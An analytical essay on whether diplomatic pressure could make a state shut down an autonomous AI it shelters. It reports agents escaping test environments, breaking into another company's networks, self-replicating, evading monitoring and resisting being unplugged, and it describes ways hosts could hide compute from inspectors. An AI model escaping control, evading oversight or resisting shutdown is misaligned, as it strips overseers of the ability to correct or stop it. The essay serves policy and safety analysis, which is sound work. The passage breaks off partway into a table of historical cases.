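# Whether Coercive Diplomacy Is Too Slow to Stop an AI Sheltered by a State

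## What it means for a state to shelter an AI, and how other states press a host

A state-sheltered AI runs outside its developer's control on a state's computers, with that state's consent. Other governments might want it shut down, but the machines would be on the host's territory and under its protection. Those governments would have to persuade the host, frighten it into acting, or remove the system by force. States have long faced the same choice over governments that harbor armed groups or wanted people. They have often tried coercive diplomacy, which means demanding that a government stop or undo something under threat of punishment, while using little or no force. Past hosts took weeks to years to give way, while AI agents in experiments have copied themselves between machines in hours. By the time pressure took effect, the host might no longer be able or willing to remove the AI.

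### What an AI needs in order to run

An AI agent is a program in which a trained model takes one action after another, such as running commands or sending messages, in pursuit of a goal. The model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. The hardware consists of accelerators, the chips built for AI work that fill modern data centers, and these need electricity and cooling. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay on AI agents that no person owns, treats the cost of running a model as the one built-in limit on how far such agents could multiply, since most other software costs next to nothing to run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, says that to escape, a rogue system of the most advanced kind would have to take its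 weights with it or rebuild them, and might then need specialized infrastructure to run on.

A government can supply that infrastructure, and more governments are building it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, keeps an index of "sovereign AI" projects, through which states acquire their own AI capacity (CNAS 2026). Infrastructure such as data centers made up 80 percent of these projects in the first half of 2026, up from 62 percent in the previous six months. Ghana and South Africa launched the first sub-Saharan African computing projects in the index. A small national data center may not have the accelerators to run a leading model, so there are fewer possible hosts than states with projects.

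*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure an uncontrolled AI would depend on: data centers, networks, power, factories and robots. The AI would need all five to function at global scale, but it could keep running in one region with only some of them. A host state with a data center, a power supply and a network connection might therefore have enough to keep the AI running, but not enough for it to expand.

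### Outside the developer's control

Researchers disagree about how serious a failure must be to count as "loss of control". The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a hypothetical situation in which an AI has strayed so far from its authorized limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose definition Gruetzemacher adopts, is stricter, requiring that the system operate outside *anyone's* control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A sheltered AI need not meet that test at first, because the host may still be able to cut its power at any time, even though its developer has lost control of it.

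In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing exploited weaknesses in the company's internal test environment, reached the open internet and got into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company. No human had approved this or knew about it. The weights never left OpenAI's own computers, as Hyperdimensional points out, and as a last resort somebody could have found the right machines and shut them off. If the same weights had been running in a foreign government's data center, only the host's staff could have reached the machines to do that.

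The essay contrasts those agents with what the AI safety researcher Dawn Song calls "self-sovereign" AI. Song and co-authors give it four characteristics: it decides for itself what to do, it finds and pays for its own computing power, it can move between infrastructure providers, and it adapts its behavior and tools to changing conditions. CNAS's *Sovereign Agents*, subtitled "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control", is also about independent agents of this kind. A sheltered AI could do without the second characteristic, because the state pays for its computing power, and probably without the third, because it has no need to move. Shelter is therefore an easier way to survive than independence, but it gives the AI a location that other states can identify and a host government whose economy, army and leaders they can threaten.

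*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a powerful rogue AI would have different motivations from human adversaries and might be impossible to deter or threaten. Nobody knows what penalty would influence such a system. Other states would therefore put pressure on the host, because governments have much more experience with what influences other governments.

### Sheltering an AI and failing to notice one

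A state shelters an AI when its government knows the AI is running in the country and lets it continue. An AI might rent computing power there under a false name, or break into a university's machines, without any official knowing. A government that has the system removed once it learns of this was a victim rather than a host, and other states only needed to tell it.

Real cases would probably be less clear. A government might doubt the evidence, or claim to. A military unit or a state-owned company might know about the AI when the head of government did not. International law may not fully excuse such a state, since a state can be at fault through neglect as well as intent. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that a state's failure to protect civilians from killing by non-state actors can sometimes violate international law, and that those actors might include AI. But a finding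 of legal fault would not settle how other states should respond. A careless government needs information and perhaps technical help, while a government that has decided to keep the AI needs a reason to give it up.

Stealing an AI is different from sheltering one. When a state steals a model's weights and runs the model under its own officers' orders, the developer loses control of the system, but humans still direct it. The harder problem is an AI that acts on its own and that a state decides to keep, and this is the case in which it matters whether diplomacy is too slow.

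A state might shelter an AI for gain. Richards and Arrington (2026) observe in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* that people have come to view advanced AI systems, once commercial software, as strategic national assets. A government that could not build such a system might be glad to take in one that reached its territory.

No public report up to early December 2026 describes a state that has sheltered an AI in this sense. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types. By October 2026, AI systems had already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, but full escape and the infiltration of an organization from within were still hypothetical. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* found that, of the incidents reported by August, only the one at Hugging Face involved an AI breaking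 out. At the end of November, Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, traced the year's headlines about escaped AI to an exploited containment system, a misconfigured evaluation, a weakness in how a coding tool handed work to its host computer, and a controlled study. None of the four involved a host government. Evidence about how a host would behave therefore has to come from crises that were not about AI.

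### Coercive diplomacy

The political scientist Alexander George worked out the concept of coercive diplomacy in the opening chapters of George and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, a collection of studies of American attempts at it since the Second World War. In his account, one side makes a demand and threatens a punishment credible and potent enough to persuade the other side that complying is in its interest. The clearest form is the ultimatum, which combines a specific demand, a deadline, and a threat of punishment for refusal. Many real attempts lack one of the three. For instance, a government may leave the deadline vague, or hint at air strikes without promising them.

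George distinguishes three aims, each harder to achieve than the last because a larger demand gives the opponent more reason to resist. Deterrence is separate from these because it concerns an act that has not yet happened.

| Strategy | What it asks of the opponent | What it might ask of a state with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Do not begin | Do not take in an escaped AI |
| Coercive diplomacy, first aim | Stop short of the goal | Disconnect the AI from the internet and give it no more accelerators |
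| Coercive diplomacy, second aim | Undo what you have done | Shut the AI down and delete every copy of its weights |
| Coercive diplomacy, third aim | Change your government | Remove the leaders who protect the AI |

George sees the third aim as being at the edge of what counts as coercive diplomacy, because it blurs the line between defensive and offensive threats. Coercive diplomacy is defensive by definition, because it responds to a move the other side has already made, whereas a threat meant to take something of value from a victim is blackmail. That distinction could be hard to maintain in a dispute over an AI. A demand that the host delete the weights is defensive, but the host might see a demand to hand them over as an attempt to seize a strategic asset, and resist accordingly.

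War can stop a sheltered AI without the host's agreement, because an army that bombs the data center physically prevents the AI from running there. Coercive diplomacy tries to change the host's decision. It may include some force, but only what George calls exemplary force, just enough to show resolve and make a threat of worse believable. In April 1961, President Kennedy ordered American "civilian advisers" in Laos to put on their uniforms. That small gesture could be effective because a credible threat of further action backed it.

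A government that tries the strategy must decide what to demand, how much urgency to create, what punishment to threaten, and whether to offer something in return. It can set a deadline, or it can announce that pressure will rise step by step, which George calls the gradual turning of the screw. In the weakest variant, "try-and-see", it makes one threat and waits for the effect before making another. An offer can help persuade the opponent when a threat alone is not enough, and it may be as small as a face-saving concession.

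Much depends on which side cares more. A powerful state can misjudge a weak one that has more at stake, and then has to choose between backing down and escalating. George also cautions that the basic model assumes a rational opponent who takes in and correctly weighs information, which real governments often fail to do. The theory identifies what a threat must achieve but cannot predict whether a particular threat will achieve it.

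### The stages of a response

Between the AI's first independent act and its removal, a response by other states would pass through six stages.

1. **Detection.** Somebody notices that an AI is acting on its own. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to do this has fallen behind what AI systems can do.
2. **Attribution.** Investigators establish which system acted and where it is running. In a harboring crisis they must also show that the host knows.
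3. **Demand.** One or more states tell the host what it must do and, if they are issuing an ultimatum, by when.
4. **Authorization.** Those with the legal power to approve sanctions or force do so. They may be a president or cabinet, a legislature, an alliance, or the United Nations Security Council.
5. **Pressure.** The states carry out sanctions, cut-offs, military deployments or limited strikes, or make the threat of them believable.
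6. **Compliance.** The host shuts the AI down, and others satisfy themselves that it has.

The first two stages can happen at different times even when everybody cooperates. Willison (2026), a software developer who pieced together the record of the Hugging Face intrusion, notes that when the company disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that an AI agent had carried it out but not which model the agent used. OpenAI publicly identified the agent as its own on July 21, but a state that wanted to keep an AI would have strong reason to stay quiet.

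Governments do not always take the later stages in order, and the stages can overlap. When the Clinton administration stepped up its efforts in Bosnia in February 1993, it demanded that the warring parties let aid through and accept a peace plan, called for tougher economic sanctions, and alluded to air power. The Security Council authorized military enforcement of its no-fly zone only in early April, though it had declared the zone the previous October. European allies' objections to going further held up the remaining steps, because the administration felt unable to act without them. George uses the episode to show how a coalition's politics constrain its threats.

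A response inside one country, by contrast, could follow the steps Gruetzemacher proposes: detection, verification, containment, neutralization of the threat, and recovery. These closely follow standard practice in computer security. Containment there means acting directly on the infrastructure, for example by closing a network or denying the AI computing power. The framework leaves geopolitics aside, but Gruetzemacher notes that an AI's entrenchment is a global matter and that dealing with it will require either coordination between states or violations of other nations' sovereignty. When the machines belong to an unwilling government, other states have to make demands, obtain authorization and apply pressure before anyone can contain the AI, unless one of them intervenes without that government's consent.

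Gruetzemacher's distinction between containment and neutralization also affects what counts as compliance. A contained AI might have left dormant copies on other devices that could restart once the restrictions ended. A host that switches off one data center in front of foreign inspectors has met the first of George's aims, but possibly none of the others.

### Response time and entrenchment time

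Response time runs from the AI's first independent act to the host's compliance or the AI's forcible removal. It includes the time other states take to detect the AI as well as the time they spend on diplomacy. If an AI begins to act on its own in early March, foreign governments trace it to its host in April, and the host deletes it in early June, the response time is three months, although the diplomatic crisis lasted less than two.

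Entrenchment time starts at the same moment and ends when the host can no longer remove the AI or would rather bear the threatened penalty than remove it. The host might be unable to remove the AI because copies are running in places the host does not control, or unwilling because its banks or army have come to rely on the system. In the March example, if the host reached either point by early May, a demand that would have worked in April would fail in June.

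A larger threat can postpone the second kind of entrenchment, where the host is unwilling to switch the AI off, because a host that would accept a trade embargo to keep its AI might not accept an invasion. It doesn't help with the first kind, because a government that has lost the ability to switch the system off cannot comply under any threat. The government may not admit this, in which case other states would keep punishing it for refusing to do something it cannot do. If the host is merely unwilling, another state might still eliminate the AI by destroying the machines after coercive diplomacy has failed. But destroying the host's data centers would not stop copies that have spread beyond its reach.

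Coercive diplomacy is too slow if the AI becomes entrenched before the host complies, and the dispute is over which would happen first.

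## The case that pressure on a host comes too late

The case that the AI would become entrenched first rests on three premises:

1. Other states need at least several weeks to make a host give way.
2. Within those weeks, the AI can spread beyond the host's reach, or become so valuable that the host would rather bear the punishment than give it up.
3. Partial measures that the host takes in the meantime, such as disconnecting the AI from the internet, do not hold it.

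If all three claims are true, the AI will be entrenched before the pressure is strong enough to work. The claim about partial measures matters because diplomats would have as much time as they needed if the host could freeze the AI in place within days. Few people defend the whole argument. Those who support parts of it have mostly written about an AI that no state protects, or about rival states with no AI involved.

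### Why pressure would take weeks

Past hosts took weeks to years to give way. Two role-playing exercises about rogue AI suggest that governments would also lose time before they confronted a host.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND, an American research organization, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not know who was behind it. One game week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried it out and had spread through computer systems worldwide. The designers chose that one-week delay, so it is not evidence of how long attribution takes. Faced with the uncertainty, the players thought that an attack by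 China would call for moves to preempt China around Taiwan, while a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They doubted that the United States could do both. A government in that position can't save time by skipping attribution, nor could one that did not yet know whether a state was sheltering the AI or was a victim of it.

In the other exercise, the players faced no unwilling host and were still too slow. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, recounts a session in Washington in which an AI went conspicuously rogue. The players shut it down internationally and unplugged the servers, but locking everything down properly took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would probably outmaneuver everyone else from there. However, they were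 judging an imagined superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and the essay concedes that present agents are not smart enough to stop anyone from unplugging them. The exercise therefore supports the first two premises only for an AI much stronger than any that has gone rogue so far.

### The self-exfiltration window

A highly capable AI that has just copied itself out of its developer's computers still depends, for a short time, on machines and networks that people can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this phase the "self-exfiltration window." The AI does not yet have backup infrastructure or copies spread across many places. Once it has both, it becomes what Gruetzemacher calls a rogue AI, which is deeply embedded, may control money or physical assets, and has prepared for attempts to contain it. Less capable systems can also be hard to remove if there are enough of them. Gruetzemacher's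 example is a swarm of modest agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and household devices.

Without a host, the difficulty is finding the right machines before the AI leaves them. If a state shelters the AI, other states might know which building it is in but be unable to enter, so the AI could use the vulnerable phase to prepare its next move. Gruetzemacher's account supports the claim that responders have a short time to act, but it gives no figure in days, so it can't establish that this time would run out before a host gave in to pressure.

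METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, went further in 2024 and argued that authorities could not practically shut down rogue agents running on hidden clusters of computers. If that is right, the host's consent stops mattering once copies reach such clusters, because neither the host nor its opponents would know where to look. Many players in the RAND exercises similarly thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as the scenario assumed.

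METR has since examined whether real agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

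These findings are about hiding inside an AI company, so they do not refute the 2024 argument about hidden clusters elsewhere. They suggest that in early 2026 agents were better at starting an unauthorized operation than at keeping it going against determined opposition. A sheltered AI would not need to hide from the people running its machines at first, but it would need to if the host changed its mind.

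### Why partial measures might fail

Among these authors, Gruetzemacher makes the clearest case that lifting containment before anyone has neutralized the AI puts responders back where they started. In the paper's example, an AI splits a dormant copy of its weights among many household devices, and a small program that follows the news reassembles the model when governments seem to be relaxing their restrictions. The revived AI might run very slowly, but it would know how its first attempt had failed.

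For a host, the equivalent would be to disconnect the AI until a deadline had passed and then reconnect it. The other states would have to begin again, perhaps with less support for sanctions than before. But Gruetzemacher's warning is about lifting restrictions too soon. According to the same paper, an AI can survive while contained, unable to act freely, and leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely could keep it contained, at great cost. So a half-measure such as disconnection might hold a sheltered AI for as long as the host kept it in force, provided that no working copies existed elsewhere. This raises the question of why other states would not accept the host's promise to keep the AI disconnected.

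### Why a growing power cannot promise restraint

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines why rational governments ever fight. War destroys things of value, so there should always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why they might not reach one: governments may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, or they may be unable to commit themselves to a deal. The second problem can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. If one side is growing stronger, it will be able to demand better terms later, and nobody can force it to keep an earlier promise not to. The declining side may therefore prefer to fight while it is still strong, even if it doesn't fear a future attack, to avoid having to accept a worse peace later.

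In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war, and that it depends on a large, rapid shift in power. Suppose a host and a coalition of other states dispute something worth 1 a year, such as the revenue from a contested region, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The host would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war today, and its AI will raise that to 70 percent from next year on.

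If the coalition fights now, it has a 70 percent chance of winning 0.8 a year, which is worth 0.56. If it waits, the host can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from a war and will not settle for less, so the coalition will keep at most 0.44. Both sides would do better than in a war now if the host agreed to take 0.35 every year, since the host can expect only 0.24 from that war and the coalition would keep 0.65. But the coalition knows that next year the host could tear up the agreement and demand 0.56.

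In general, if Δ is the rise in the host's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the stake that war destroys, a sufficiently patient coalition prefers to fight now whenever

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side is what the coalition would lose from the shift in power, and the right side is what the coalition and the host together save by not fighting. When war destroys a fifth of the stake, the condition holds if the host's chances of winning rise by more than 25 percentage points. If the AI raised them only from 30 to 50 percent, the coalition could keep 0.6 of the stake by waiting and would have no reason to attack.

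The speed of the host's rise matters because the host can make concessions while it is still weak. Suppose the coalition values each year at 90 percent of the year before. If the host's power jumps after one or two years, even conceding the whole stake until then would not be enough to dissuade the coalition from acting. If the jump comes after three years, those concessions would be enough. A sheltered AI that transformed its host's military within months would leave almost no time for them.

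This makes a host's promise to keep its AI under guard hard to believe. The better the AI is, the more the host gains by breaking the promise, and the less other states can do about it afterward. But Fearon notes that a rising state can avoid being attacked by giving up or limiting the source of its new strength. A host could surrender accelerators or the AI itself. Powell discusses a related model in which two states bargain over territory that confers military power. If small transfers change the balance only slightly, the two can keep making concessions without a war. A host could hand over accelerators a few at a time, but a working copy of the weights is harder to divide.

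In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies this theory to a conflict between AI systems and humanity that involves no host states. Goldstein expects AI to gain power in sudden jumps, because new abilities can appear abruptly as developers use more data and computing power, and because AI systems may speed up their own improvement. An agreement about an off-switch would then be especially difficult, since accepting one would weaken the AI. A host that relied on the AI for its new strength would have a similar reason to refuse an off-switch under foreign control.

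### What the theory implies about timing

Bargaining theory only partly supports the view that pressure comes too late. It explains why diplomacy might fail, but it also predicts that well-informed rivals would see the shift in power coming and use force early, perhaps before the AI was entrenched. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies the theory to states racing to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk of early attacks. The AI would survive only if other states waited despite the incentive to strike.

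*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests why pressure on a host might come too late. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks on a rival's program might not work. China and the United States, which lead in AI, both have nuclear weapons, and according to the paper it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. These points are about a race between major powers. Disbelief could delay action against any host, but fear of nuclear retaliation would protect only a host that had nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them.

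History also gives reason to doubt that this logic alone would lead states to strike early. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, but Fearon thinks it hard to argue that this fear by itself produced the war, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war. Promises of restraint may also help when rivals are unsure how much power will shift. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States could reassure adversaries if it gained a decisive advantage from AI, finds that credible promises are difficult to make when adversaries are very confident that the United States would gain and abuse such an advantage. It argues that when they are less certain, reassurance could keep their fears below the level at which they would start a preventive war. A host might find it easier to reassure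 its rivals in the early weeks of a crisis, because nobody would yet know what its AI could do.

### Whether a few weeks are enough

The premise most open to doubt is that the AI could become entrenched within weeks. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture" in which people come to depend on AI, lose their own skills and let oversight decay, but this takes years. Bargaining theory doesn't support the premise either, because it assumes a rapid shift in power and does not show that an AI could produce one in a month. Even if the AI designed a brilliant weapon, manufacturing it would take time.

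The claim about spread is stronger, since AI agents have copied themselves between machines in hours. It is much less clear whether governments could find the copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI escapes, copies itself to many rented servers and kills hundreds of people in a cyberattack, after which governments shut down and delete every copy. That scenario is an illustration and the Washington exercise was a game, so neither can settle what would happen. The host might also help limit the spread, because a government that kept an AI for its strategic value would not want copies running in other countries. The AI would be beyond recovery only if it also escaped the host's control, kept its copies hidden and found accelerators to run them on before the host gave in to pressure.

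## The case that there is usually time

People who expect pressure to work in time do not have to deny that AI agents can copy themselves in hours. They can argue that copying is only a small part of becoming entrenched, and that frightened governments would move faster than governments have in the past. In its strongest form, their case has three premises:

1. Past coercion was slow mainly because the coercing states cared little about the outcome, so its length says little about a crisis they feared.
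2. A copy of the weights has little power on its own. To become hard to remove, an AI needs accelerators, electricity, money and people, and it can gather these only slowly and in view of others.
3. A host has an address, trade and leaders that other states can threaten. An AI scattered across hidden machines has none of these, so shelter can make an AI easier to reach.

Fear would make other states respond faster, and a slow build-up would mean the AI took longer to entrench itself. The argument is only that there is usually time, so a single host that held out would not refute it, but it would fail if the states most likely to shelter an AI were the exceptions.

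### Whether fear speeds up coercion

In Bosnia in 1993, the Clinton administration delayed its next steps because its allies objected. A government that feared for its own survival might not have waited. *Strategies of Coercion are Effective* (Borghard 2021) disputes the assumption in its title. It finds that American coercion has a limited record of success and often fails because the United States overlooks how much more the other state may have at stake. A dangerous AI could reverse that imbalance, since the coercing states might think they had the most to lose.

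Explicit threats of violence have a better record than coercion in general. *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, by Tim Sweijs of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, compiles 87 ultimatums issued between 1920 and 2020. The targets complied in almost half the cases, and in most cases that escalated, the coercers got what they demanded. Governments probably issue ultimatums when they are already prepared to fight, which may explain some of their success. But a frightened coalition would probably be prepared to fight too.

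Such a coalition could also show its resolve quickly. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* found that the United States succeeds significantly more often when it moves forces into a region from outside, very likely because doing so puts its own people at risk. Against weak states, ships and aircraft improve the odds of success, while ground troops worsen them. Aircraft can arrive within days, which suits a crisis in which time is short.

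Strong motives do not guarantee compliance, though. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States badly wanted the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, to give up al-Qaeda's leaders. Jakobsen (2007), in *Coercive Diplomacy*, describes how Washington at first refrained from attacking the Taliban's front lines and offered, unconvincingly, to leave the regime in place if it complied. Coercive diplomacy failed when the Taliban would not comply, and Washington escalated to full-scale force. Still, the high stakes led Washington to act quickly, and the bombing began within a month of the attacks.

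The bigger difficulty is that other governments would have to be frightened before they acted quickly. September 11 made the danger obvious within hours, but a sheltered AI might do nothing alarming for weeks. Until something frightened them, these governments would have no more reason to hurry than those that coerced slowly in the past.

### Why a copy of the weights is not enough

The argument about hardware comes from a debate over AIs with no host. Segerie (2024) opened the debate with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post about AIs that can copy themselves, fund themselves and adapt to attempts to stop them. In the post's example, renting a GPU costs $1 an hour, so an AI that can steadily earn that much can pay for a copy, which can then earn money for further copies. Segerie thought the number of copies would probably level off, but that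 a fully adaptable AI would by then be past the point of no return, because a single surviving copy could start the spread again.

One commenter replied that such AIs would live at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off people trying to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing power. Any that spent large sums of money would also have to fool the police. The commenter made an exception for superintelligent systems, which he or she thought could do all of this. Others objected that an AI with good hacking skills could steal computing power or the companies' latest advances.

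Another participant thought that people might never shut down every rogue AI of roughly human ability. Agents could recruit people to buy GPUs in shops, or run small installations in ordinary office buildings in countries with lax rules. But the participant also thought the world could deny rogue AIs access to most of the GPU supply, and that the AIs' position would worsen as companies became more careful about who received newer chips.

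AI agents have become much better at hacking since 2024, so theft is a stronger objection than it was. A host also makes part of the original reply irrelevant, because a sheltered AI does not have to earn money or hide from the local police. But few governments could make their own accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the factories need. If these companies' home governments agreed, they could stop new deliveries to a host.

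The existing stock of chips is harder to control. The research organization Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is a small share of the total but far more than a single AI needs to keep running.

Electricity also limits growth. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that getting power and a grid connection can take years even in parts of the United States, which is among the fastest countries at this. Growth depends on technicians too, because they have to replace failed parts and keep the power on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss when AI could sustain itself without any people. Cotra thinks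 this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. Until AI can sustain itself, it needs human help, and a host that turned against it could tell its technicians to stop work.

### Whether other states would notice

An AI's growth gives other states more time only if they see it happening. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reviews the theory that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. In the main example, the United States leads and China watches. Delaney argues that even if AI systems took over AI research and progress sped up sharply, the change would probably take months to years, likely giving China time to notice and respond.

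Delaney also gives several reasons for doubt. A breakthrough in algorithms could produce a jump, though that would be surprising given how steady progress has been. Many influential people in China doubt that the present approach will lead to superintelligence. Spies can report what a program is doing more easily than anyone can predict its effects. There is also no clear red line, so a state could expand its computing power a little at a time without ever provoking a response.

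Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. If it did expect that, Delaney gives it a 60 percent chance of acting strongly enough to delay the American work by at least six months. Together, these give a 42 percent chance, so even a rival with good intelligence would more likely than not fail to cause such a delay. Much of that doubt is about whether China would risk a war, and has little to do with time.

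The argument also applies imperfectly to a sheltered AI, because its developer has already done the months of training that a foreign intelligence service might have observed. Other states could notice only the growth that came after the AI arrived, and a model that was dangerous on arrival might not need to grow much.

### How a host gives other states a handle

If a host government gives in to a threat, its staff can switch off the machines. This is the main reason to think that a state's shelter could work to an AI's disadvantage.

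Research on terrorism offers some support. Carter collected new data on terrorist groups for *A blessing or a curse?* and found that a state sponsor's resources helped a group maintain itself internally. But when the sponsor also provided a safe haven, the state the group was fighting was more likely to eliminate it by force. A haven could expose an AI in a similar way, although an AI can keep working copies in other countries.

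Barnett (2026) mainly argues in *The Closing Window* that governments may soon lose their ability to restrain AI, but accepts that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to have their AI hardware tracked. Barnett adds that enough untracked hardware in such states could make tracking unworkable.

The handle is less useful for proving that an AI is gone. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte. A host that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it. Other states could then keep pressuring a government that had already complied, or accept that a hidden copy might remain.

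### Hosts that already own large data centers

The claim that an AI gathers resources slowly is weakest when the host state already has them. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, according to Barnett, but a cluster of only a few GPUs can run it afterward. Larger models need more. One participant in the 2024 debate described a hypothetical ten-terabyte model split across 20 machines with eight data-center GPUs each. At 160 GPUs per copy, a data center with 10,000 such GPUs could run about 60 copies on the day the AI arrived, and each copy could work on many tasks at once.

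Such sites are spreading. Brookings cites agreements, announced in May 2025, to build data centers for the most advanced AI in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. But outsiders can target a site of that size. Brookings calls data centers "costly to conceal", and an attacker who disables the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East. A host's large data center might therefore help an AI entrench itself sooner but also make it easier to remove by force.

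A state can locate a data center without knowing what is running inside it. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, says that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not reveal who uses it. If banks and hospitals used the same data center as the AI, a strike would harm them too.

### Hosts that conceal the AI

Concealment becomes much easier as the installation shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of one Nvidia H100 accelerator:

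| Size of site | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | A cooling plant that is unusually large for the building; satellites mostly find such sites |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 H100-equivalents | A 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling equipment |

These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a state might not need the public grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

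A host could also spread the AI over many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines this tactic for a secret training run in the United States. Smaller sites are harder to recognize, but the operator needs more of them for the same computing power, which gives inspectors more chances to find one. If one in 1,000 candidate buildings held part of the network, inspectors choosing at random would need about 3,000 visits to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and an unwilling host would not let them in.

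Shelter also removes one of the best ways to find an AI. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists about detecting uncontrolled AI and concluded that the most reliable place to look is the internet traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An AI on a host's own machines gives outsiders much less to observe, so other states would have to rely more on spies and leaks.

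Even so, a host that is likely to be caught may decide that hiding the AI is not worth it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* states the condition for a rational evader, who hides only if

*p* × penalty < (1 − *p*) × gain,

where *p* is the chance of being caught. If that chance is 20 percent, a threatened penalty worth more than four times the gain is enough to dissuade the host. Fear could make other states willing to threaten a penalty that large, but the host would also have to believe them.

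### Hosts with nuclear weapons

A nuclear-armed host could make the fastest options too dangerous. Delaney ranks attacks on a rival's AI program from cyberattacks and covert sabotage up to missile strikes and nuclear detonations, and thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. No two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major war, while states already treat cyberattacks as normal. Against such a host, other governments would probably rely on hacking, export bans and sanctions, which might fail or take a long time.

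The hardest cases also overlap, because the two countries that lead in AI both have nuclear weapons. The argument that there is usually time applies much better to a state with a modest data center, many trading partners and no nuclear protection, so its strength depends partly on which kind of state would take in an AI.

### The questions that divide the two views

The two sides disagree about four matters of fact:

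1. How slow does coercion have to be? If past delays came from indifference, fear would remove much of them. If they came from the work of gathering evidence, reaching agreement and moving forces, fear would help less.
2. How fast does the AI gain real capacity? Copying a file can take hours, but the AI also needs enough hardware outside the host's control to survive the host's decision to shut it down.
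3. How fast does the host become dependent? A government that relied on the AI might accept heavy penalties to keep it, while one that came to fear the AI might give it up before anybody threatened a penalty.
4. Does late pressure still help? If other states could still cut the AI off from new accelerators, or persuade the host to restrict it, missing the first few weeks would do less harm than if entrenchment were final.

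## How long past hosts took to give way, and where the time went

Past crises are the most direct evidence on whether coercion has to be slow. Governments have often confronted states for sheltering armed groups and wanted men, and the dates of the best-known cases are public, so we can work out which stage of the response took the most time.

The table gives two durations for each case. The first starts with an early attack by the people the host allegedly sheltered, which is the nearest equivalent to an AI's first independent act. The second starts with a formal demand or an open threat of war.

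| Host | Early attack | Demand or threat | Pressure | Outcome | Time from attack | Time from demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | December 21, 1988: bombing of Pan Am flight 103 | November 27, 1991: American and British demands | UN sanctions from April 15, 1992 | April 5, 1999: two suspects handed over | 10 years 3 months | 7 years 4 months |
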